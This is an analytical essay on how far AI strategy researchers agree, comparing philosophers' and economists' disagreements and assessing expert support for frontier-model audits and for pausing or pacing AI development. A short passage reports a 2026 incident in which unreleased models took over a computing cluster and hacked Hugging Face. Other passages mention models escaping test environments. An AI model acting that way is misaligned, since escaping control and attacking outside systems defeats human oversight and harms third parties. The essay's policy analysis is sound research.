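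Smith does not extend this conclusion to other disciplines, where the effects of bias are milder. AI strategy may be a difficult case, because many people in the field hold strong convictions and events seldom correct them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence on long-run questions than on near-term forecasts, where we can check how often the forecasters are right.

In *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*, Keren argues that philosophy's primary goal, if it has one, is to understand philosophical problems rather than to answer them. People can understand a problem better without agreeing on its solution. They can also know an answer without understanding much, for example when they learn it from a reliable expert. Keren cites a survey in which 47% of philosophers thought philosophy makes a little progress and 42% thought it makes a lot, so pessimism is less widespread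 than Chalmers supposed.

Keren's defence only partly fits AI strategy. A funder who understands the arguments about a single AI project knows which facts matter and can spot a bad proposal. But the funder still has to decide whether to support the project, and people do AI strategy research largely to inform such decisions.

Helton (2022) goes further in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, arguing that convergence may be a bad sign. Helton imagines two large, very long-lived communities of philosophers. In one, nearly everyone agrees on the basic questions and argues only about details. In the other, people defend every possible position, and each generation overturns the assumptions of the last. Helton finds it obvious that the first community falls short of the ideal in some way, whereas the second might be flourishing.

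Not everyone shares that intuition, so Helton also offers an argument that doesn't need it. It is extremely hard to imagine how an ideal community could reach agreement using anything like today's philosophical methods. So either convergence is at odds with philosophical progress, or those methods are so crude that philosophy is still in something like a pre-scientific age.

The second possibility seems more plausible for AI strategy. Whether a policy reduces the risk of catastrophe is a question of cause and effect, and it has an answer even if nobody can yet find it. Still, if every AI strategist agreed today about how superintelligence will behave, Helton's suspicion of dogma would be appropriate.

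### What economists disagree about

Economists also advise governments on complicated systems, and surveys of their opinions can separate disagreement about facts from disagreement about values. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, surveyed specialists at 40 leading American research universities in 1996. They received answers from 65 labour economists (a response rate of 39%) and 69 economists who studied taxation and public spending (66%). They asked each person about four things:

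- policies, such as whether to raise the minimum wage;
- economic quantities, such as how many teenagers would lose their jobs if it rose by 10%;
- values, such as how to weigh efficiency against equality;
- the political party they identified with.

The economists disagreed widely about policy. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour), the typical standard deviation was about 29, almost exactly that of answers spread evenly over the whole scale. At least 75% of respondents took the same side on only one of the 13 proposals, a higher petrol tax.

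In the survey by Fuchs and colleagues, respondents' policy positions were usually more closely related to their values than to their estimates of economic quantities. This conflicts with the economist Milton Friedman's view that people disagree about policy mostly because they predict different effects. If Fuchs and colleagues are right, better estimates alone would not have produced agreement. But they chose which quantities to ask about and may have missed some that mattered. People may also adjust their stated values to fit the policies they already support.

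The economists were also overconfident. They gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the true figure, but for most quantities a large proportion of these ranges did not include the group's average estimate.

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, found more agreement and no sign of rival camps. They studied 80 questions that the University of Chicago's business school had put to a panel of distinguished economists. Only 6% of the answers contradicted the panel's consensus, and on 32 questions nobody contradicted it.

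Much of the agreement comes from the counting method, which treated "uncertain" as compatible with the consensus. About a quarter of the answers were "uncertain" or "no opinion", and 30% differed from the most common answer. According to *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, the 41 panellists were also a selected group and do not represent economists in general. In a wider survey, 49.3% of economics professors opposed raising the minimum wage, and Democratic and Republican voters often gave quite different answers.

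Gordon and Dahl's most useful finding for AI strategy is that the economists on the panel agreed more on questions that had been researched more. Questions with a large academic literature drew 25 percentage points fewer uncertain answers than questions with none, and 8 points fewer answers against the consensus. The panel was almost evenly divided on whether cheap gas from fracking would greatly increase American exports, a subject with little research. More research may have produced agreement, but economists may also write more about questions they know how to answer. Either way, we should expect less agreement in AI strategy, where most questions have only a small literature.

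In a similar survey, AI strategists would each answer questions about policies, the effects of those policies and their own values. Suppose two funders agree that a programme costing $10 billion would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. One counts only the 8 billion people alive today, which gives 80,000 expected lives saved at $125,000 each. The other also counts future generations, for a total of 800 billion people, which gives 8 million expected lives saved at $1,250 each. If a health programme could save a life for $5,000, the first funder would choose the health programme and the second would choose the AI programme. They disagree about whose lives to count, so no forecast would resolve their disagreement, and a survey covering only policies would not reveal its source.

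### What is particular to AI strategy

Economists can at least compare many countries and years, but advanced AI will arrive only once. Suppose a policy, if it works, reduces the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%. If governments adopt it and no catastrophe follows, the odds that it works rise only by a factor of 0.82 ÷ 0.80, or 1.025. Someone who thought the policy had a 50% chance of working would move to 50.6%. Supporters could say that the policy had prevented a catastrophe and critics that there had never been any danger, and neither would have much evidence.

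Many of the outcomes are also distant. A forecast about 2100 will not resolve during the careers of most people now arguing about it, and decisions about AI cannot wait that long.

AI models also change from one generation to the next, whereas the coin in the merging example has the same bias on every toss. Test results from one year may therefore be weak evidence about the next. Acemoglu and colleagues mention the economist Mordecai Kurz's work on people who agree about long-run frequencies but whose beliefs fail to merge because the world changes.

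Governments and companies react to advice. If strategists agree that a rival country is two years behind, a government may relax its efforts and let the rival catch up. If they agree that an accident is likely, companies may take precautions that prevent it. An accurate warning then looks like a false alarm, and people will disagree about whether the danger was real.

Finally, people want different things from AI. Some care most about avoiding extinction, others about freedom, equality or faster medical progress. Researchers can sometimes find policies that serve several of these aims. Where the aims conflict, more evidence will make the trade-off clearer without settling which aim should take priority.

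### Grounds for optimism

These difficulties are much less severe for near-term questions. AI is advancing so quickly that events have already settled some forecasts for 2029 or 2030. For example, people who thought AI could not make mathematical discoveries this decade have seen the same results as everyone else.

Frequent forecasts also help with Smith's worry about competence. Someone who guesses on 100 independent questions with even odds will get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time. If forecasters answered 50 such questions a year, two years of results would identify many who do better than chance. Governments would then have better reason to trust these forecasters' shared forecasts about the next year or two, although the results would not prove that they are right about 2100.

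Strategists may also have disagreed so much because they had not tried very hard to agree. The reader who thought Muehlhauser too pessimistic in 2021 had worked on long-term government planning and was surprised that the field made so little use of its usual methods, such as lists of plausible intermediate goals, near-term scenarios and tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis. People at several research organisations repeatedly told the reader that this sort of policy research was not happening. The reader thought strategists could learn from how forestry planners and risk managers handle long horizons. Muehlhauser, however, had found that work on intermediate goals seldom changed minds.

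Planning methods are unlikely to settle what superintelligence would do, but they don't require people to agree about that. In assumption-based planning, planners list the assumptions that a plan depends on, choose signs that would show an assumption is failing, and decide in advance how they would respond. They might rely on hardware controls until a small laboratory comes within a year of the leading companies, and then put more effort into defences. People with opposed forecasts could accept such a plan because it consists largely of conditional theses.

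More effort may still produce less than hoped. In a separate online discussion, another reader thought valuable work on intermediate goals was possible if people reasoned backwards from the outcomes they wanted and tested their ideas against criticism. But that reader also thought that people working on strategy full-time usually produced no more of value than people writing about it in their spare time.

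### What each type of question can support

The prospects differ so much from one type of question to another that a single standard for the whole field would be misleading.

| Type of question | Agreement among researchers | Stable recommendations | Narrowed cruxes | Shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term facts, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year | Likely after the date passes, because everyone sees the same result | Limited, because advice that depends on current abilities has to change with them | Likely, if people agree on a test and a date beforehand | Essential, because a vague term lets both sides claim to have been right |
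| Long-run forecasts, such as the risk of catastrophe by 2100 | Unlikely on the probability; possible on negative and conditional theses | Possible for policies that are worth adopting under very different forecasts | Partial, because people can find the decisive questions but may be unable to answer them in time | Possible, but common definitions will not make the forecasts agree |
| Choice of action, such as whether to have a single AI project | Possible if the policy is cheap and few people think it harmful; unlikely if they dispute whether it helps or harms | Possible if the advice includes conditions for changing course | Possible for effects that a trial or a comparison between countries could measure | Useful if it specifies who does what; misleading if it covers up different proposals |
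| Values, such as how much future generations count | Unlikely to result from evidence, though arguments may persuade some people | Possible if one policy serves several values | Possible in part, because people can separate values from facts, but evidence cannot settle what remains | Possible, and useful for showing where the real disagreement lies |

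## Two claims tested: outside audits and slower AI development

AI strategists probably agree most that outsiders should audit the companies building the most advanced AI, and have probably made the least progress towards agreeing on whether to slow AI development. Both impressions look different depending on whose views they describe, on which question and over what period.

### How many experts support audits

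The best evidence of agreement comes from a survey reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, ran the survey from 26 April to 8 May 2023 and invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Fifty-one replied (55.4%), including Muehlhauser. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, and 98% agreed somewhat or strongly that "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models".

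That is probably 50 of the 51 people who replied. Even if all 41 who didn't reply opposed audits, 50 of 92, or 54%, would support them.

But the respondents agreed with almost everything. Support averaged 85.2% per statement, only one of the 50 statements lacked a majority, and 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement, and they consider the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice open questions. Some respondents may have pictured audits starting within a year or two, and others only as AGI approached.

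For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to judge whether 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, including attacks on critical infrastructure and discrimination. Of these, 76 (25%) replied. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before a model's release would be effective. Respondents also picked the ten measures they thought would work best. Almost two-thirds chose audits, compared with the 37% (10 ÷ 27) expected if they had picked at random. This is stronger evidence than the 98%, because everyone who chose audits had to leave out another measure.

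The respondents had to assume, however, that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. In practice, people dispute all three. Industry was also underrepresented, making up 17.2% of the people invited but only 7.9% of those who replied.

Without a repeat of the 2023 statement, nobody can say whether agreement on audits has grown, shrunk or stayed the same. The apparent fall in support from 98% to between 62% and 87% is false churn, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. The contrast between Muehlhauser's "very little consensus" in 2021 and the 98% also doesn't show rapid convergence, because he was describing private conversations about the field's goals, while the survey was about good practice at companies.

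### What governments and companies have adopted

Laws requiring audits have lagged behind expert support for them. In 2023, nearly all the surveyed experts wanted audits of frontier AI developers, but no American state required them. California and New York later passed laws on these developers, but neither law kept the audit requirement that advocates had pushed for, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

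On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

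The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind, but in December 2026 it secured a promise of audits itself. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised to set up internal safety teams and bring in outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their internal controls, so an auditor who starts on time may spend the first month without those standards to audit against.

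The law and the pledges show that some politicians and companies now accept some form of outside audit. They are not evidence that researchers have changed their minds, or that those who supported audits in 2023 would support these versions.

### Who audits, with what access

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a disagreement about who should audit AI models. Some developers say they are better at evaluating their own models because they know how to write prompts that bring out a model's full abilities. Researchers reply that a company has a conflict of interest when it designs tests that could reveal dangers in its own product.

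People who want outside audits still have to choose between private auditors and government ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit, so that nobody has to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

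Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of audit by how much the auditor must take on trust. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, they see more confidential material and assess risks across the company. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

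Some outside reviewers already see confidential material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, lists what Anthropic gave the reviewers, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that outsiders can't see, such as internal tests of how well its models do AI research, so most readers have to trust the reviewers' judgement.

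The Illinois law and the proposal by Brundage and colleagues would produce rather different audits. The left column of answers below describes the proposal's long-term ideal, and the right column comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Question | Brundage and colleagues | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| How do they protect the auditor's independence? | Standard contracts, cooling-off periods between jobs, and new ways of paying that make auditors depend less on the company | The company may pay, but not according to the result; neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
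| What does the auditor see? | Model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, depending on the level | Everything "reasonably necessary", though the company may restrict copying and note-taking |
| What is the standard? | The company's claims and policies, regulations and best practice in the industry | The duties in the law, including the company's own safety framework |
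| How often? | Periodic reviews, extra reviews after major changes, and continuous monitoring | Once a year |
| Who gets the report? | The board and executives in full, and sometimes regulators; the public may get a summary | The public and the state, with redactions |
| Who checks the auditor? | An "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw accreditation | No special body, though the auditor must have demonstrated competence |

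The difference between a compliance audit and a safety audit is easy to overlook, but a company could pass the first and fail the second. Suppose a company's framework allows it to release a model that gives useful help in up to 30% of tests about making biological weapons. A compliance auditor would ask whether the company ran the tests and respected the limit. A safety auditor would also ask whether 30% is far too high.

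The word "audit" has different meanings in different proposals. Uuk and colleagues used it for an outside judgement of a model's safety before release, Illinois uses it for a yearly check on compliance, and the White House wants auditors to "monitor" safety. These uses fail the translation test because, if each party replaced the word with a description of what it meant, they would be asking companies to do different things.

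### What an audit leads to, and what it misses

The experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues were less supportive of immediately halting development or deployment, one possible consequence of failing an audit. Between 51% and 78% thought that having a third party set red lines that trigger such a halt would effectively reduce risk, roughly ten points below their support for the audits themselves.

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, and up to $3 million for later violations. For the smallest company the law covers, with $500 million in revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue, and the law doesn't stop a company from releasing a model after a bad report. The SAFE AI Act would let the federal government block dangerous models, so people who all support "audits with consequences"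 may still disagree about whether anyone should have that power.

The statement that won 98% support concerned audits before deployment, but an audit shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which unreleased models took over a computing cluster. The blogger thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company noticed only after the models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

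In 2023 the experts were much less keen on extending safeguards to models that companies use internally. On a scale from −2 to 2, pre-deployment audits averaged 1.8, while a proposal to treat internal use much like an outside release, with a risk assessment first, averaged 1.0. Brundage and colleagues now want audits to cover internal use, and the Illinois law requires companies to manage the risks of internal use. But a yearly check might still miss a problem that lasts a few months.

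The legal definition of a frontier model may leave a larger gap. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If Kaplan counts operations as the Illinois law does, those models are outside the law's definition, and a developer whose models all stayed below that threshold would need no audit.

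### Verdict on audits

The broad advice appears in Muehlhauser's April 2023 list and the joint essay in *Asterisk*, and still appears in Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 recommendations. But the sources overlap. Noemi Dreksler worked on both surveys and on *Frontier AI Auditing*, and the people who propose audits belong to a small policy community.

| Meaning of "converged" | Verdict | Missing evidence |
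|---|---|---|
| Agreement among researchers | Very high on the general idea in 2023; no measurement of change | The 2023 statement put to the same people again, with questions about who audits and with which powers |
| Stable recommendations | Yes for "outsiders should audit"; not shown for any particular design | Dated advice from the same people at the finer grain |
| Narrowed cruxes | A little: the questions about access and payment are clearer, but no opponent has named one as decisive | Trial audits at different levels, and advance statements of what results would change each side's mind |
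| Shared vocabulary | The same word for several different checks | A survey in which respondents choose between descriptions that leave out the word "audit" |

### From "pause" to "pacing"

In 2021, Muehlhauser found no consensus on basic questions, including whether faster or slower progress would make an AI catastrophe less likely. People still disagree about this, but their proposals have changed.

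In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wanted researchers to use the pause, which never happened, to write safety rules that independent experts would audit.

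The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the opposing case that September in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Belrose argued that people learn to align AI by working with capable models, so a pause would hold back safety research as well. Countries that did not join would continue developing AI. Computing hardware would also keep improving, so AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended.

The size of that jump depends on how the pause ends. Suppose the computing power used in the largest training runs quadruples every year, doubling every six months. Without a pause, it might grow by about 41% after three months and by another 41% three months later. After a six-month pause, companies could double it in one step. Governments could make companies scale up gradually afterwards, but that would require controls that last longer than the pause.

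The experts who took the 2023 survey answered a few weeks after the letter appeared. Three of the statements bear on slowing down:

| Companies should ... | Average score (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| increase the computing power of their largest training runs only gradually | 1.2 |
| not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | 0.6 |

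Most experts therefore already supported a conditional pause, though the statement did not specify which capabilities were dangerous enough. Company employees supported it slightly less than the others (1.4 against 1.9), a difference that could be due to chance. The last statement drew the most disagreement in the survey, at 16.2%.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing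 AI "if it ever becomes necessary".

"Pacing" is therefore a different proposal from a pause. The 2023 signatories wanted companies to stop at once, while the 2026 signatories wanted governments to prepare a way of slowing down that they might never use. A person can consistently oppose the first proposal and support the second.

### What the signatures show

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) announced that "America's AI architects are converging on a chilling consensus" that progress may soon have to slow. The signatures are weaker evidence than this suggests. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask from the day of publication, with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

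| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The letter had 1,324 signatures across all companies when Willison (2026) wrote about it in early August. Senior staff signed at a higher rate than others. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. People who did not sign may have disagreed, feared annoying their employer or not seen the letter. The signatures also cannot show that anyone was converging, because there is no earlier count of the same people.

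The signatories wanted different things. One OpenAI employee who signed opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Another, Micah Carroll, wrote that people might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Their incompletely theorized agreement is concrete enough to act on while governments are only developing tools, but it may break down when somebody proposes to use them.

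Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, criticised the letter's statement that society might need time to "address emerging risks". Soares suspected that readers would think of models that break out of secure test environments, while some signatories meant machines that replace humanity. Soares also thought security measures would be futile once AI systems began seriously improving themselves. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because it let people sign without accepting one view of the danger. The ambiguity may be politically useful, but it makes the letter a poor measure of what its signatories believe.

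### The case against slowing down

In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) reports two accusations against the signatories, that they want regulation to protect their companies from competition and that they are exaggerating what their products can do. O'Callahan, who also signed, considers the signatories he knows sincere, but sincere people can still support rules that benefit their employers. The accusation about competition is stronger against some forms of pacing than others. If governments limited only the most advanced models, the leading companies would have to wait while others caught up, but if every developer had to meet the same expensive conditions, the leaders could afford them most easily.

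Other critics fear an international authority with too much power. To make sure nobody is secretly automating AI research, inspectors might need access to data centres around the world, and governments could use that access to spy on companies or suppress rivals. People who give this danger great weight consider even preparing a mistake, because governments are more likely to use a power once they have it. Supporters answer that without preparation, a government facing an emergency would have to rely on much worse methods.

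Delay also has a cost. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year through better medicine. A six-month delay would then cost 500,000 lives. With 8 billion people alive, a reduction in the risk of extinction of 0.00625 percentage points would save the same expected number:

500,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000625.

On these figures, anyone who thinks a delay would reduce the risk by more than that should accept the delay. An opponent who expects a less careful country to take the lead may think the delay would *increase* the risk, in which case it would cause more deaths on both counts. The disagreement is about the sign of the effect, as it was in 2021.

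The value of slowing down may depend on when it happens. thezvi quotes a commenter, Nick, who used to think slowing down was pointless, since pausing for a year at GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would have changed nothing. Nick now thinks six extra months could be decisive, because AI agents have made the best alignment researchers much faster. If agents make these researchers five times as productive, a six-month pause allows as much alignment work as 30 months did before. That weakens Belrose's objection that a pause would deprive researchers of capable models, but only if the pause comes late and researchers can still use the models they have. It doesn't answer the objection about other countries.

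The Institute for Progress replied to the letter nine days later with its low-regret recommendations, which rely partly on a longer American lead and include no way to shut down training runs. A country 12 months ahead could spend six months on safety and still be first, but a country two months ahead could not. A longer lead helps only if the leader is willing to use the time for safety. If the leader keeps racing, the policy only makes AI arrive sooner, and thezvi does not expect people to be willing to use up a whole lead very often.

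Supporters also differ on how hard it would be to make companies slow down together. Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race, and a company that slows down alone gets 0. If racing alone brings 4, each company gains by racing whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so somebody has to enforce a limit. But if racing alone brings only 2, because an uncontrollable AI would harm the winner too, each company would rather slow down as long as the other does, and reliable inspections might be enough.

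### What to measure and what to limit

Governments would also have to decide what to limit. In the December 2026 post, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in AI capabilities. A fixed cap on the computing power used in training runs would therefore gradually lose its effect. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a run of 10²⁶ operations would achieve after two years what had previously taken 9 × 10²⁶. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting how much of it companies use for experiments might work better.

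This bears on the earlier dispute about whether a small laboratory could build superintelligence. Both sides can now ask how much computing power it takes to discover better algorithms, and how much it takes to use algorithms that others have discovered. If discovery takes enormous computing power but use takes little, hardware controls would slow the leading laboratories without stopping others from copying leaked algorithms.

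The SAFE AI Act would let the American government limit how fast capabilities themselves grow. That avoids the problem with counting operations, but it requires good tests, and METR warns that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The draft has one Republican backer and is not law. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, wrote in July 2026 that many experts thought an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress had passed it in December, they would have started only about a month before those two years were up.

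### Whether the cruxes are narrower than in 2021

| Crux | Supporters of pacing | Sceptics | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will automated AI research advance too fast to control? | There is a real risk, perhaps within two years | Obstacles such as a lack of real-world data may slow it down | Repeated outside measurements of the speed of research |
| Would a delay reduce the risk? | Yes, if researchers use it for alignment and security | No, if less careful rivals catch up or progress jumps afterwards | Partial evidence from the size of the lead and the rate of safety research |
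| Can inspectors detect cheating? | Probably, if governments develop the tools early | Secret projects and better algorithms may get round them | Trials in which one team hides a training run and another looks for it |
| Who should control the pace? | Governments, through democratic decisions and international agreements | Anyone with that power may abuse it or protect favoured companies | Only partly a question of evidence, because people value freedom and safety differently |

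The first and third cruxes are clear improvements on the broad question of 2021. People can collect evidence on both within a few years, and some are already doing so. METR has published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. If METR repeated the assessment every few months, both sides could see whether progress was speeding up as the signatories fear.

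The second crux is still Muehlhauser's question, with conditions added. The conditions let two people agree that a late, verified slowdown would be safer than an early one by a single country, even if they disagree about whether the late one would help. The fourth crux is harder to settle with evidence, and some opponents care about it most. Better inspections would not reassure someone who fears the inspectors, or Soares, who doubts that oversight can contain a self-improving AI.

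So the dispute has narrowed among people who would slow AI under some conditions and not others, but it has narrowed little between those who want a ban and those who oppose any international control. The number of questions has not fallen, and no one has surveyed opponents on which of the four questions they accept as decisive.

The debate over slowing AI development keeps repeating the same arguments about whether a slowdown would do more good than harm. The proposals have changed, though, from an immediate six-month halt to tools for a slowdown that may never happen.

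| Meaning of "converged" | Verdict | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among researchers | Considerable support for a conditional pause in 2023, and for preparation among senior company staff in 2026; no measured trend | The three statements from 2023 put again to the same people, and to critics of both letters |
| Stable recommendations | No on when to slow down and by what means; possibly on the principle of stopping if AI becomes too dangerous | Dated advice from people who signed or declined to sign in 2023 and 2026 |
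| Narrowed cruxes | Yes on the speed of automated research and on inspections; little on the sign of the effect or on who should have control | Written predictions from both sides of which findings would change their advice |
| Shared vocabulary | Partial: "pacing" marks a real distinction, but its users would accept anything from modest tools to a ban | A list of specific measures that each signatory would count as pacing and would support |
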